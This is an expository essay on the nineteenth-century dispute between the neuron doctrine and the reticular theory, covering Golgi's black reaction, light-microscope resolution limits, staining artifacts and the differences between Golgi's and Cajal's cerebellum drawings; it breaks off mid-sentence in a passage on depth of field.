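# The neuron doctrine, the reticular theory and the problem of staining artifacts

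## What the two theories claimed and what a light microscope could show

The neuron doctrine is the view that the nervous system consists of separate cells, which touch but do not join. According to the rival reticular theory, nerve cells join to form a continuous network. Anatomists argued over the two from the 1880s until the 1950s, when electron microscopes first showed a gap between one nerve cell and the next. The best-known opponents were Camillo Golgi, an Italian physician, and Santiago Ramón y Cajal, a Spanish anatomist. Both relied on a silver stain that Golgi had invented in 1873 but drew opposite conclusions from it.

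Microscopists have to kill, harden, slice and stain tissue before they can see much, and any of these steps can create an artifact, a feature of the image that comes from the method and not from the tissue. Artifacts contributed to the dispute, and each side accused the other of mistaking them for real structures.

### Nerve cells and the cell theory

A typical nerve cell has a cell body, which holds the nucleus, and two kinds of branches. The dendrites divide like a tree and mostly stay near the cell body. The axon is a single thin fibre that can run a long way, giving off side branches (collaterals) before it splits at its end. The dispute began before these names existed. Wilhelm His, an anatomist in Leipzig, proposed "dendrite" in 1889, and Albert von Kölliker, the senior German histologist of the time, introduced "axon" in 1896, according to *The Original Histological Slides of Camillo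 Golgi and His Discoveries* (Bentivoglio, Cotrufo and colleagues, 2019). Golgi called dendrites "protoplasmic processes" and the axon the "nervous prolongation".

In 1838 and 1839 Matthias Schleiden and Theodor Schwann proposed the cell theory, which holds that all plant and animal tissues consist of cells. Nerve tissue looked like an exception. Mid-nineteenth-century stains coloured only the cell body and the first stretch of its branches, so nobody could follow a thin axon to its end (DeFelipe 2025, *Cajal and the discovery of the Golgi method*). Microscopists saw a tangle of fibres between the cell bodies but could not tell which cells the fibres belonged to. Textbooks therefore treated fibres and cells as separate components of nervous tissue. The 1891 edition of Quain's *Anatomy* still did so, in a passage that *Recent Discoveries in the Nervous System* reproduces.

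Karl Deiters instead used a needle under the microscope to tease single cells out of the spinal cord of an ox, and he drew them with one straight axon and several dendrites. But he also drew additional fine fibres springing from the dendrites, and once a cell had been pulled loose, no one could tell where its finest branches had gone. Anatomists also already knew that a muscle fibre has many nuclei inside one membrane, and *The discovery of the growth cone and its influence on the study of axon guidance* traces the idea of a continuous nervous network partly to that finding.

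### Two different networks

Joseph von Gerlach, professor of anatomy at Erlangen, gave the reticular theory its first influential form in 1871 and 1872. He had improved the staining of nerve tissue with carmine, a red dye, and with gold chloride. He held that dendrites divide more and more finely until they merge into a network, and that some axons arise directly from a cell body and others from this network. Every cell would therefore be connected to the rest through both its axon and its dendrites. Bentivoglio and colleagues describe Gerlach's nervous system as a syncytium, a tissue in which cells share one continuous cytoplasm within one membrane.

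Gerlach's May 1872 paper on the human cerebrum described a coarse mesh of fibres that was already visible at 60× magnification. Bock (2013), in *Cajal, Golgi, Nansen, Schäfer and the Neuron Doctrine*, defends Gerlach against the charge of irrationality because he reported what his stains showed, and the stains did not show the finest branches. That seems fair, though a mesh visible at that magnification is much stronger evidence that fibres cross than that they fuse.

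Golgi rejected this network. With his own stain, the black reaction, he could follow dendrites to their tips, and he found that many ended freely at the surface of the brain or against the wall of a blood vessel. He concluded that dendrites probably help to feed the cell. His network, which he named the diffuse nerve network, lay in the branches of the axons. In his lecture Golgi (1906), in *The neuron doctrine*, distinguished two types of cell. The axon of a type I cell gives off collaterals but keeps its identity and usually becomes a long nerve fibre. The axon of a type II cell divides again and again near the cell until no main fibre remains. Four things then make up the network:

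- the collaterals of type I axons;
- the whole branching axons of type II cells;
- side branches from the nerve fibres that connect directly with type I cells;
- a large number of other fibres that break up into fine threads, as type II axons do.

Golgi was less definite about whether these threads fuse than his reputation suggests. He reported fibre-to-fibre connections in the spinal cord that formed a real, closed lattice. Yet he also thought fusion was unnecessary, because naked fibres running so close together had contacts "more than sufficient for an impulse to be transmitted in any direction". He would not, however, give up the idea that nerve cells work in groups, through a common organ, and never as individuals.

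### The neuron doctrine and its separate claims

The opposing view developed from several kinds of work within about five years. In October 1886 His reported that nerve cells in human embryos begin as separate bodies, each of which grows its own axon. Garrison, Morton and Norman write in their bibliography of medical history that most historians regard this as the first clear statement that nerve cells might be independent, and that on His's account any fusion would have to happen later. In January 1887 August Forel, a psychiatrist in Zurich, argued from the effects of injury. When he cut a bundle of fibres, the cells the fibres belonged to degenerated but their neighbours did not. Fridtjof Nansen, then a museum curator in Bergen, searched the nervous systems of small sea animals and found no certain case of anastomosis, the fusion of two fibres so that their contents are continuous. In 1888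 Cajal proposed in his study of the cerebellum of birds that axons end freely, just as dendrites do. Kölliker saw Cajal's slides in Berlin the next year and began to champion his work.

Wilhelm Waldeyer, professor of anatomy in Berlin, reviewed all this in a German medical weekly at the end of 1891 and coined the word "neuron". He had done no research of his own on how nerve cells connect, as Cajal later remarked with some irritation. In his summary the nervous system consists of innumerable neurons, "anatomically and genetically independent of each other", each with a cell body, a fibre and terminal branches. "Genetically" here refers to development, since the modern concept of the gene did not yet exist. Other anatomists soon enlarged the summary, and the full doctrine contains at least five claims:

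- **One cell in the adult.** The cell body, the dendrites and the axon with all its branches belong to a single cell. Fibres are parts of cells and not a second ingredient of the tissue.
- **One embryonic origin.** Each neuron develops from one embryonic cell. The opposing idea was that a nerve fibre forms when a chain of cells fuses end to end.
- **A functional unit.** Each neuron acts as an individual in carrying impulses and passing them on.
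- **A nutritional unit.** The parts of a neuron depend on their own cell body for survival, so a fibre that loses its connection with the cell body dies.
- **Contact without fusion.** Neurons touch, and impulses pass at the places where they touch. Ramón y Cajal (1906), in *The structure and connexions of neurons*, put this as contiguity in place of continuity. Waldeyer himself was neutral on it.

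In 1891 Cajal added the law of dynamic polarization, which he developed alongside the Belgian anatomist Arthur van Gehuchten. It states that impulses travel through a neuron in one direction, from the dendrites and cell body into the axon and out along its branches. Cajal reasoned from the retina and the olfactory system, where it is known where the signal starts. There he found that the dendrites faced the source and the axons led away from it. He argued that if this arrangement held wherever he could check it, the shape of a cell would reveal the direction of impulses elsewhere in the brain.

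Each of these claims could be true or false independently of the others. A fibre might grow out of one embryonic cell and later fuse with its neighbour, in which case the claim about origin would be true and the claim about contact false. Golgi raised this objection to the evidence from embryos. Two cells might be anatomically distinct yet hardly ever act singly. An impulse might pass from one dendrite to another across an intact boundary, which would break the law of dynamic polarization even though the cells were separate. Golgi did not consider that law an essential part of the doctrine. Guillery (2007), in *Relating the neuron doctrine to the cell theory*, argues that the doctrine goes well beyond the cell theory and that present-day evidence no longer supports many of the claims it adds.

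Golgi and Cajal seem to have differed little over fusion. Golgi allowed that contact might be enough, while Cajal, who insisted on contact, supposed that a granular cement held the surfaces of the two cells tightly together. They differed much more over where the connections are. Cajal held that the branches of an axon always make contact with the cell body or dendrites of another neuron, and never only with other axon branches. Golgi thought that axon branches meet one another and that the dendrites are outside the network. A microscopist with a good stain could hope to settle where the connections are by following fibres to their ends, but seeing whether two surfaces fuse where they meet would require resolving much smaller details.

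### Fixing, cutting and staining

Fresh brain is soft, decays quickly and shows almost no detail under a microscope. Anatomists therefore first fix the tissue, which means treating it to preserve and harden it. Golgi soaked blocks of tissue in a 2 to 2.5 per cent solution of potassium dichromate for one to fifty days, or longer.

The next step is cutting, by hand with a razor or on a microtome, an instrument that holds the block steady and controls the thickness of the slice. A thin section lets light through easily, but the blade cuts most branches short, and a severed fibre can look like one that ends there. A thick section keeps the branches but piles many fibres on top of one another at different depths. Golgi chose thick sections. Bentivoglio and colleagues examined 38 slides that survive from his laboratory and found some sections more than 150 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre)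 thick, which they could read only by refocusing continuously. Golgi made such thick sections transparent by washing them in alcohol, clearing them in creosote and turpentine, and covering them with resin.

The anatomist also has to give the tissue contrast. Dyes such as carmine and haematoxylin bind chemically to particular components of the cell. They colour the bodies of many cells well but their fine branches poorly. In impregnation, a metal salt, usually of silver or gold, settles on or inside certain structures, for reasons that Bentivoglio and colleagues say are still not fully understood. In the black reaction, silver chromate fills whole cells, including their dendrites and axons, but only about 1 to 5 per cent of the cells in view. The other cells are invisible, so the anatomist can see the branches of the filled ones against a clear background.

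### The resolution limit

No stain could have settled the question of fusion directly, because of the way lenses form images. Light spreads slightly as it passes through a lens, so that each point of the specimen becomes a small blurred disc. When two points lie so close together that their discs overlap, the eye sees one object. The smallest distance at which a light microscope can still separate them is roughly

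d = λ / (2 × NA)

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA is the numerical aperture of the lens, a measure of how wide a cone of light it gathers. (Precisely, NA is n × sin α, with n the refractive index of the medium between specimen and lens and α half the angle of the cone.) In air the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1. A drop of oil between the slide and the lens raises it to about 1.4 in the best objectives. For green light, with a wavelength of 550 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), this gives

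d = 550 / (2 × 1.4) ≈ 196 nanometres.

The disputed gap, now called the synaptic cleft, is about 20 nanometres wide, though DeFelipe gives a range of 10 to 20. The best light microscope therefore falls short by a factor of ten or more. Violet light of 400 nanometres improves the limit only to 143 nanometres. Separating two surfaces 20 nanometres apart with the same aperture would require a wavelength of 2 × 1.4 × 20 = 56 nanometres, far into the ultraviolet, where glass and air are opaque. Greater magnification does not help, because it enlarges the blur too.

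In practice, resolution was often worse than this. Anatomists tended to cover black-reaction sections with resin but no cover glass, and oil lenses are of little use on such slides. Bentivoglio and colleagues, who avoided oil to protect Golgi's preparations, used an objective with a numerical aperture of 0.65. Its resolution limit is 550 / 1.3, or about 423 nanometres, roughly twenty times the width of the cleft.

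The limit applies to separating objects, not detecting them. A fibre thinner than 196 nanometres can still be visible if silver has made it black enough, although it will look thicker than it is. But two blackened fibres 20 nanometres apart look like a single fused fibre. When a blackened fibre lies against an unstained cell, it appears to end freely, and an observer cannot tell from the image whether a membrane closes it off or the silver merely stopped there. At this scale, an apparent fusion and an apparent free ending were each compatible with both theories.

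Cajal knew about the coarser version of the problem. *Unraveling Cajal's view of the olfactory system* quotes his warning that the silver deposit sometimes runs from one fibre to another where the two cross, and so imitates a branch or an anastomosis. He recommended using high-power lenses and accepting only branches that lie in one plane of focus and have the small triangular thickening of a true fork. This method helps with fibres that cross at slightly different depths, but it cannot reveal a gap of 20 nanometres.

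Everyone who took a position on fusion was therefore inferring it from where fibres seemed to end, how they grew, what died after a cut, or which way impulses would travel. The English physiologist Charles Sherrington, who introduced the word "synapse" in 1897 for the supposed junction, was careful about this. In a later passage that DeFelipe reproduces, he called a surface of separation between neurons likely, citing both the histology and one-way conduction in spinal reflexes. Cajal could be equally careful. In 1906 he conceded that "our assertion can go no further than the revelations of contemporary methods," and he allowed that some future stain might reveal closer connections between neurons that seemed only to touch.

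### Timeline, 1871 to the 1950s

- **1871–1872:** Gerlach describes a continuous network of dendrites.
- **1873:** Golgi publishes the black reaction.
- **1877:** Edward Schäfer, an English physiologist, reports that the nerve elements of jellyfish do not join, as Bock points out in tracing the doctrine's forerunners.
- **1886–1887:** His, Forel and Nansen reject the network independently of one another.
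- **1888:** Cajal publishes his first study with the black reaction, on the brains of birds.
- **1889:** Cajal shows his slides in Berlin and wins over Kölliker.
- **1891:** Waldeyer names the neuron and summarises the doctrine; Cajal states the law of dynamic polarization.
- **1897:** Sherrington introduces the term "synapse".
- **1898:** Bibliographies of the doctrine already run to more than 400 works, according to Rosenthal, in *Der gegenwärtige Stand der Neuronlehre*, who names István Apáthy, Albrecht Bethe and Franz Nissl as its chief opponents.
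- **1906:** Golgi and Cajal share the Nobel Prize and give opposing lectures.
- **1933:** Cajal publishes his last long defence of the doctrine.
- **1950s:** Electron microscopists obtain the first images of the synaptic cleft.

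## How the black reaction works and why it stains so few cells

Golgi made the black reaction by combining two chemicals he already knew. Between 1870 and 1872 he had hardened brain tissue in potassium dichromate to study glia, the supporting cells of nervous tissue. Silver nitrate was already used to blacken the substance between cells in linings such as the inner wall of blood vessels, as Bentivoglio and colleagues explain. In February 1873 Golgi wrote to a friend that the combination would show the supporting framework of the cerebral cortex "even to the blind". DeFelipe quotes this letter and Golgi's paper from that August, which describes hardening the tissue in potassium or ammonium dichromate, then leaving it for a long time in a 0.5 or 1 per cent solution of silver nitrate.

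### From a block of tissue to a filled cell

Laboratories still follow the same order. De Carlos and Borrell (2007), in *A historical reflection of the contributions of Cajal and Golgi*, describe a version that includes osmium tetroxide, a fixative that Golgi added later to speed up the process:

1. Cut the brain into pieces 4 to 5 millimetres thick.
2. Soak them for one to seven days in 2.4 per cent potassium dichromate with a little osmium tetroxide.
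3. Rinse them twice in 0.75 per cent silver nitrate, until no more brown precipitate comes off.
4. Leave them in fresh silver nitrate for one or two days at room temperature.
5. Embed the pieces lightly in paraffin and cut sections 100 to 250 micrometres thick.

SynapseWeb, a University of Texas site on the fine structure of nerve tissue, gives an even simpler recipe, in which tissue already fixed in formaldehyde spends two days in 2 per cent dichromate and then two days in 2 per cent silver nitrate. Neither recipe has a step that would restrict the stain to nerve cells, let alone to a few of them.

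The chemistry is that of a school precipitation experiment. A dichromate solution always contains some chromate, and when silver ions diffuse into the soaked tissue the two combine into a salt that hardly dissolves in water:

2 Ag⁺ + CrO₄²⁻ → Ag₂CrO₄

Silver chromate is dark brownish red, and a cell packed with it looks black. In 1971 chemists used X-ray diffraction to confirm that filled neurons contain silver chromate and no other detectable compound of silver or chromium.

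Spacek (1989), in *Dynamics of the Golgi method*, filmed the reaction. He took slices of cortex about 2 millimetres square and 100 micrometres thick, already soaked in dichromate, put them under a coverslip and replaced the dichromate with silver nitrate. In the first minutes a fine dark precipitate formed along the edges, and a brownish tint spread about 0.3 millimetres inwards. After about seven minutes small shrub-like deposits appeared at scattered points. These were nucleation centres, where a dissolved substance first becomes solid and from which more solid can grow. Threads of deposit grew from these centres and from the cut edges. Most of the threads were dendrites filling up, and the deposit moved along them into the cell body. Sometimes it started in the cell body and moved outwards. It usually advanced by 1 to 7 micrometres a minute, though early on it could reach 3 micrometres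 a second. After half an hour growth was very slow, and many neurons were more or less full.

Spacek stopped the reaction with glycerol and examined the same slices in an electron microscope. The youngest deposits contained granules about 10 nanometres across, which grew and merged until they filled the whole width of the branch. They did not cross the cell's outer membrane or its internal membranes.

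*Dynamics of Golgi impregnation in neurons* (1992) compared such slices with whole blocks left in silver nitrate for 30 minutes to 24 hours, and distinguished two ways in which a cell fills. Where the knife has cut a cell open, crystals can grow into it directly from the surface of the tissue. Deeper down, the deposit spreads into cells from nucleation centres. In both cases, the deposit then fills the cell as if the cell were a ready-made channel. But a deposit that begins outside the cells spreads into the narrow gaps between them.

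Mishqat's encyclopedia article *Camillo Golgi's Black Reaction for Staining Neurons* places the silver chromate mainly around the cell membrane, but Spacek's electron micrographs show that the deposit in a well-stained neuron lies inside the cell. This matters for the dispute over fusion because a coating could spread across the surfaces of two cells that only touch, whereas a filling that stops at membranes should pass from one cell to another only if the two are continuous.

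### Cajal's changes

Cajal knew of the black reaction before 1887 but did not think it worth using. The textbook he relied on for technique, by the French histologist Louis Ranvier, gave it only a few indifferent lines, DeFelipe reports. Then Luis Simarro, a psychiatrist in Madrid, showed him good preparations. When Cajal tried the method himself, he found it too unpredictable, so he began adapting it to each tissue. According to De Carlos and Borrell, he varied how long the tissue stayed in the dichromate and osmium mixture, depending on the part of the nervous system, the species and the age of the animal.

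Cajal also introduced double impregnation, which Mishqat describes as two short soakings in silver nitrate instead of one lasting a day or two. In the usual recipe, the block also goes back into the dichromate mixture between the two. Cajal found by trial that this worked, though nobody in 1888 could have known why. Spacek's films suggest that it works because a second supply of chromate and silver would let half-filled cells go on filling and might start new nucleation centres.

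Cajal's choice of young tissue mattered more. Many axons in an adult vertebrate have a sheath of myelin, a fatty insulating layer, and the black reaction mostly fails to stain them. In an adult brain the anatomist therefore sees only the first stretch of such an axon. Myelin forms late in development, so Cajal turned to embryos and very young animals. In these he could follow axons to their last branches, which he described as "perfectly free". The cells were also smaller and the nests of fibres around them simpler. Golgi had already used newborn and even fetal animals for his spinal cord preparations, but Cajal used young tissue systematically. This left him open to Golgi's objection that fibres might still fuse later.

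Cajal apparently cut thinner sections than Golgi, although historians sometimes credit him with thicker ones as well. His sections were thick compared with those that anatomists cut for ordinary dyes. Bentivoglio and colleagues could measure only two of Golgi's surviving sections, which were about twice as thick as Cajal's. This is a small sample, and the dated slides in the collection mostly come from 1899, long after Cajal's first papers. Still, the extra thickness would have made some fibres harder to trace. Bentivoglio and colleagues could follow separate axons where they ran side by side in a bundle. Where bundles met, the fibres crossed and overlapped at different depths, and they think Golgi would probably have lost track of them.

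### Which cells fill

The usual estimate is that 1 to 5 per cent of cells fill, although SynapseWeb gives 1 to 10. Spacek attributed the low figure to the small number of nucleation centres, because a cell in his slices filled only if part of it lay within one. The share of cells that filled also changed with the size of the slice, the width of the agar frame around it and how often he renewed the silver nitrate. If he is right, whether a cell fills depends on its position rather than its type.

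An anatomist who generalises from the black cells needs them to be a representative sample. If the reaction stained large neurons more often than small ones, for instance, it would give a distorted picture of the brain however sharp each cell looked. Pasternak and Woolsey (1975), in *On the "selectivity" of the Golgi‐Cox method*, tested for such bias by counting every neuron in a single barrel of the mouse cortex, a small area with clear boundaries. Barrels are clusters of neurons in the fourth layer of the area that handles touch. Each has densely packed sides around a sparser hollow and mainly serves one whisker. They impregnated the tissue by the Golgi-Cox method, which uses a mercury salt in place of silver. They then added a Nissl stain, which colours the bodies of all neurons, so that they could also count the cells the first stain had missed.

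In ten hemispheres, the method filled between 0.73 and 2.26 per cent of the cells, with a mean of 1.29 per cent. The filled cells were larger on average than the others, by a statistically significant amount, but the metal deposit seemed to account for the difference. When Pasternak and Woolsey removed the deposit, stained the same cells with the Nissl dye and measured them again, the cells were smaller by an amount consistent with the original difference. After correcting for this, they found no detectable difference in size between filled and unfilled cells. Filled cells also occurred in the sides and the hollow of the barrel about as often as neurons in general did. Pasternak and Woolsey concluded that this variant impregnates barrel neurons at random.

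That conclusion applies only to one layer of one cortical area in the mouse, stained with a mercury method that neither Golgi nor Cajal relied on for the work in dispute. Pasternak and Woolsey checked size and position, so they could have missed a preference for cells with a certain chemistry or in a certain state at death. The threefold spread between hemispheres also shows how much the outcome depends on the individual preparation. Elsewhere the reaction is plainly not random, since it avoids myelinated axons, and Cajal would not have needed a different timetable for each region if all regions stained alike. Pasternak and Woolsey's result does remove the worry that black cells might be black because they are unusually big.

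### Acidity and the choice of salt

In *The acidophilic nature of neuronal Golgi impregnation*, Stefanović, Ristanovic and colleagues (1998) studied what the first bath does to the tissue. They soaked slices of formaldehyde-fixed rat brain in one of several potassium salts, at pH 6 (slightly acid) or pH 7 (neutral), and then put all the slices into silver nitrate.

| Salt in the first bath | Result at pH 6 | Result at pH 7 |
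|---|---|---|
| Dichromate or chromate | Dense, even filling of the cell | Partial filling, heavy around the nucleus |
| Phosphate | Dense, even filling of the cell | Partial filling, heavy around the nucleus |
| Chloride | None | None |
| Nitrate | None | None |

The phosphate result is surprising because it means the reaction can work without chromium. We learn little from the failure with nitrate, since silver nitrate dissolves easily and leaves nothing behind to fill a cell. Chloride is a better control because silver chloride is highly insoluble. It still filled no neurons, so the ability to form a solid with silver is not enough. Stefanović and colleagues proposed that the reaction depends on ions that have picked up a hydrogen ion and carry a single negative charge. Chromate and phosphate both form such ions, and form more of them in acid.

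Angulo and colleagues (1994), in *Golgi-Colonnier Method*, emphasised chromium. They worked with a variant of the black reaction that uses glutaraldehyde, another fixative, and measured how the chromium changed during the first bath. Fresh dichromate contains hexavalent chromium, which gradually becomes trivalent as it reacts with the tissue. Neurons filled satisfactorily only when hexavalent chromium made up between 45 and 70 per cent of the total, whatever else the experimenters varied. The bath's rising pH tracked the change closely enough for a technician to use it to decide when to stop. Trivalent chromium can bind proteins to one another, and they suggested that this cross-linking inside neurons is the key event.

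That does not work well as a general explanation, because the first bath in the phosphate experiment contained no chromium. The two might be reconciled if the proteins need to be cross-linked but what links them does not matter much, since formaldehyde also cross-links proteins and had already done so in the rat slices. The two studies agree better on acidity. The bath becomes less acidic when a block stays in dichromate too long, and less acidic baths gave poor filling in the rat slices.

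Both lines of work explain why one block stains well and another badly, but not why one neuron in a block turns black while its neighbour, in the same bath at the same pH, stays clear. Spacek proposes that a nucleation centre touched the first neuron but not the second. This seems the best account available, though it remains unclear why the centres form at some points and not at others. Golgi and Cajal knew even less about the mechanism, and philosophers have since asked how far they were justified in trusting the stain.

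### The odds of seeing both sides of a contact

The selectivity that makes single cells visible also hides most of their connections. Suppose that each neuron fills independently of the others, with the probability that Pasternak and Woolsey found. The chance that both members of a connected pair fill is then

0.0129 × 0.0129 ≈ 0.000166,

or about one pair in 6,000. At their lowest rate it falls to about one in 19,000 and at their highest it rises to about one in 2,000. Even if 5 per cent of cells filled, the figure would be only one in 400.

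An anatomist tracing an axon starts from a cell that is already black, and the chance that a given partner is also black is 1.29 per cent, or about one in 78. If the axon touches 100 different cells, the chance that at least one of them has filled is 1 − 0.9871¹⁰⁰, or roughly 73 per cent. A patient observer with many slides could therefore find some contacts where both cells were visible, provided that the axon had filled to its tips. At nearly 99 contacts in 100, though, the black fibre met an unstained cell.

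The assumption that cells stain independently is also doubtful. A nucleation centre that touches two neighbouring cells may fill both, which would make black pairs more common than the calculation allows. But a filling cell uses up silver and chromate, and may leave too little nearby for its neighbours to start, which would make pairs rarer. Pasternak and Woolsey's comparison of sides and hollows does not settle the question, because neighbouring cells could influence each other in either part of the barrel.

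Cajal therefore had to infer many contacts between cells from the shape of the unstained spaces. When the branches of a black axon formed a basket around a clear space the size and shape of a cell body, he concluded that a cell body was there. This was a good way to infer where axons ended, but not whether they fused with the cells.

### What each theory predicts

Given what Spacek found, the two theories predict different results on a black-reaction slide. If nerve cells fuse, no membrane separates their contents at the junction, so a deposit that spreads through one cell should continue into the next, and a single nucleation centre would blacken a connected group of cells. If the cells are separate, the deposit should stop at the edge of each, and the slide should show single black cells scattered among clear ones.

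Slides show mostly single stained cells, which is strong evidence against Gerlach's network. Dendrites are fairly thick and fill readily, and neighbouring cell bodies in the cortex lie only tens of micrometres apart, close enough for a deposit that grows for half an hour to reach. If the dendrites formed a continuous network, the stain should routinely have produced clusters of black cells.

The same evidence is weaker against Golgi, whose network lay in the finest branches of the axons. A deposit might well stop growing before it got through them. At the usual rate of 1 to 7 micrometres a minute, it covers 30 to 210 micrometres in the half hour before growth slows, while many axons run for millimetres. The comparison is only rough, because those rates come from dendrites in thin slices and blocks stay in silver for a day or more. And if Golgi's threads only touched, as he allowed they might,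 the deposit would stop at their membranes, as Cajal's theory also predicts.

If the black deposit stops partway along a fibre, the fibre appears to end there. Myelin has the same effect, and so does sectioning the tissue when it cuts off the rest of a branch. These errors favour the neuron doctrine because they make a continuous fibre look like one that ends freely. But an observer who already believed in a network could assume that the fibre continued into it. Golgi, for example, wrote in the caption to one of his plates that an axon he could no longer follow was on its way into the diffuse net.

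False junctions, which appear to support the reticular theory, arise where black fibres cross or lie too close together for the microscope to separate. Spacek saw the deposit spreading between cells, which suggests another cause, since a film of silver chromate in the gap between two black fibres would look just like a bridge. Mishqat writes that Cajal used the stain to detect spaces between axons and dendrites, and that this confirmed the neuron doctrine. But Cajal cannot have seen the synaptic cleft itself, and a wider space might only have meant that the stain had not filled one of the fibres to its end.

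Attempts to reduce one kind of error tend to increase the other. More silver, a longer bath or a second impregnation should carry the deposit further along each fibre and leave fewer false endings. But they also put more black fibres and stray precipitate into the same thickness of tissue, which makes false junctions more likely.

Anatomists could still learn something from where stained fibres appeared to end. If the deposit ran out or a blade cut the fibres, they should end at arbitrary points. Cajal found that the axons of one kind of cell in the cerebellum repeatedly ended in the same way, in nests around the bodies of the large Purkinje cells. Chance failures of the stain were unlikely to produce that pattern, but a systematic failure could if something about the fibre or its surroundings always stopped the deposit at the same place, as myelin does. To rule that out, Cajal needed a stain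 that worked by different chemistry, and he used the dye methylene blue for some structures.

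## Golgi's and Cajal's drawings of the same tissue

Golgi contradicted Cajal most directly over the nests around the Purkinje cells. Both men stained the cortex of the cerebellum, the folded structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, and drew it for their Nobel lectures. Sotelo (2010), in *Camillo Golgi and Santiago Ramon y Cajal*, calls the cerebellum the battlefield of the neuron doctrine. Its cells lie in regular layers, so it is fairly easy to match a fibre in one man's drawing with the same fibre in the other's.

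The outer layer, called the molecular layer, has few cell bodies but many dendrites and thin fibres. Below it, the Purkinje cells stand in a single row. Their dendrites spread up into the molecular layer, and their axons run down into the white matter through the granular layer, which is filled with tiny granule cells. Many histologists described the small cells of the molecular layer between 1871 and 1888 (Sotelo, 2015), so nobody doubted that these cells existed. The dispute was about their axons, which run down towards the Purkinje cells.

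### Baskets or a network

In his lecture on 11 December 1906, Golgi went through the neuron doctrine claim by claim and concluded that none of Waldeyer's arguments withstood examination. He brought up the Purkinje cells early because he considered Cajal's account of them the starting point of the law of dynamic polarization. Golgi said he had verified that the axons from the molecular layer "only pass near the cells of Purkinje" on their way to a rich network in the granular layer.

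Three of Golgi's figures illustrate this. One shows bundles of fine fibres that descend from the small cells of the molecular layer, pass the Purkinje cells and divide repeatedly until they become part of the network. Another, which he described as an exact reproduction from life, shows more closely the fibres crossing the surface of the Purkinje cells. The third shows the network spread through the granular layer. Sotelo interprets this last drawing as showing the descending fibres fusing with all the other axons in the layer, including those that enter the cerebellum from elsewhere in the brain.

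Cajal spoke the next day and described a different ending for the same fibres. In his account, the axon of a small star-shaped cell in the molecular layer gives off several branches and then bends down to the body of a Purkinje cell. There its twigs thicken and form a tight basket around the cell body, and the basket often tapers to a point underneath. His main figure shows these baskets together with the branches that each Purkinje axon sends back upwards. He had only recently traced those branches to their endings, which were small rings on the Purkinje dendrites. He also drew climbing fibres, which wind along the Purkinje dendrites, and mossy fibres, which end among the dendrites of the granule cells. He gave all these fibres definite endings on particular kinds of cell.

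Sotelo set drawings by the two men side by side and compared them with what anatomists now know:

| Feature | Golgi's drawing | Cajal's drawing | Present knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches that the Purkinje axon sends back | At least six | One | One to three, usually one |
| Spines (tiny projections) on the Purkinje dendrites | Absent | Present | Present |
| Axons descending from the molecular layer | Continue into a network in the granular layer | End around the Purkinje cell | End around the Purkinje cell |

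Cajal's drawings are more accurate on all three points, but Golgi drew other parts of the tissue accurately. He showed Purkinje dendrites ending freely. He also drew the cells of the granular layer that Cajal later named Golgi cells, with an axon that immediately divides into dense branches near the cell. Sotelo compares that drawing with a Golgi cell from a 16-day-old mouse bred so that these cells fluoresce, and the axon spreads in the same way.

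Golgi and Cajal also disagreed less about the descending axons than the table suggests. The pointed lower end of the basket, called the *pinceau* (French for "brush"), surrounds the first stretch of the Purkinje axon, just below the cell body. Some of the fibres therefore do run past the cell body towards the granular layer, as Golgi said. He and Cajal differed over whether these fibres stop where the granular layer begins or continue into it, among the many other axons there.

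Golgi's count of six branches may be a related mistake. He may have taken fibres that merely crossed the Purkinje axon for branches of it, the kind of error Cajal warned about, but one drawing is not enough to establish this.

### What Golgi meant by an anatomical fact

In the English text of his lecture, Golgi says only that the neuron doctrine was "generally recognized to be going out of favour". The Public Domain Review's *Early Illustrations of the Nervous System* exaggerates this when it says he called the theory a fad.

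He also conceded that in black-reaction preparations one can follow the branches of a cell for a long way "without it being possible to detect anastomoses", and he found it easy to understand why this had led people to think of the cell as a unit. Four of his own figures support this. They show a Purkinje cell, a cell from the granular layer and two cells from the spinal cord, each on its own, with an axon that branches but joins nothing. Apart from the lattice he reported in the spinal cord, he did not base his argument on fusions he had seen, and he did not need to, since he thought impulses could pass between threads that only touched.

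He nevertheless called the network "an entirely distinct anatomical entity" and denied that it was a hypothesis. His reasons were that he could see threads from several sources entering the same region, and that every nerve element in the brain and spinal cord contributed to the network in some way. From this he concluded that the network "proves the anatomical and functional continuity between nerve cells".

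If threads from every cell enter a common felt, and impulses can cross wherever two threads touch, it follows only that the cells are functionally connected. Their substance could still be separate, for the reason Golgi had just given. He seems to have used "continuity" sometimes to mean a physical join and sometimes an uninterrupted path for impulses.

Barbara (2009), in *Cajal—Golgi*, reads Golgi's lecture as the opening of a campaign against the neuron as the central functional unit of the nervous system. This reading best explains Golgi's concessions, because if he mainly opposed the idea that single cells act independently, he had less need to insist that they fuse. But what he said about the Purkinje cells was an anatomical claim about where certain fibres go, and it was wrong even on this reading.

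### The network's late appearance in the drawings

Golgi did not always draw nerve cells as a merged network. His biographer, Paolo Mazzarello, and the neuroanatomist Elio Raviola re-examined the papers he published between 1873, the year of the black reaction, and 1885, just before he turned to malaria research. In *The diffuse nervous network of Camillo Golgi*, Mazzarello (2011) reports that the drawings of the cerebellar cortex and olfactory bulb from those years show each axon branching independently. In his 1906 lecture, by contrast, Golgi showed a network of joined nerve fibres occupying the entire granular layer. Raviola and Mazzarello conclude that Golgi at first represented nerve cells as discrete units and merged their axons only later, when he was defending the reticular theory before an audience.

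Golgi already believed in a network by 1885, when a caption in his book described an axon he had lost sight of as continuing into the diffuse net. But at that stage he presented the network in the text as an inference, while his drawings recorded what he could trace. This makes it harder to argue that he saw a network from the beginning because he believed in one.

In his drawings of neurons for an 1883 treatise, Golgi also added arrows running from the dendrites to the axon, which Bentivoglio and colleagues take to mark the direction of the impulse. Eight years later, Cajal and van Gehuchten stated this direction as a law, which Golgi then criticised. His early drawings evidently did not illustrate the position he defended in Stockholm.

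It is less clear why the picture changed. Golgi may have drawn the network of 1906 to persuade, as Raviola and Mazzarello's wording suggests. He may also have been working from different preparations. He returned to nerve tissue in 1897 after more than a decade of malaria research and university administration, and Bentivoglio and colleagues write that he modified his recipe, probably to get less precipitate and paler staining. If the new recipe filled more of the fine axon branches, the granular layer would have looked more tangled than it had in the 1870s. He does not state in the lecture how he prepared the sections for his network figures, or which animal they came from. He also included drawings of separate cells in the 1906 lecture, so the change was not due to a general inability to see neurons as distinct.

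### Overlapping fibres

According to Mazzarello, Garbarino and Calligaro (2009) in *How Camillo Golgi became "the Golgi"*, the network Golgi thought he saw was an illusion created by the axons of different cells, which overlapped and interlocked.

Some optics shows how this could happen. A lens gives a sharp image of only a thin slice of the specimen, whose depth is roughly

n × λ / NA²

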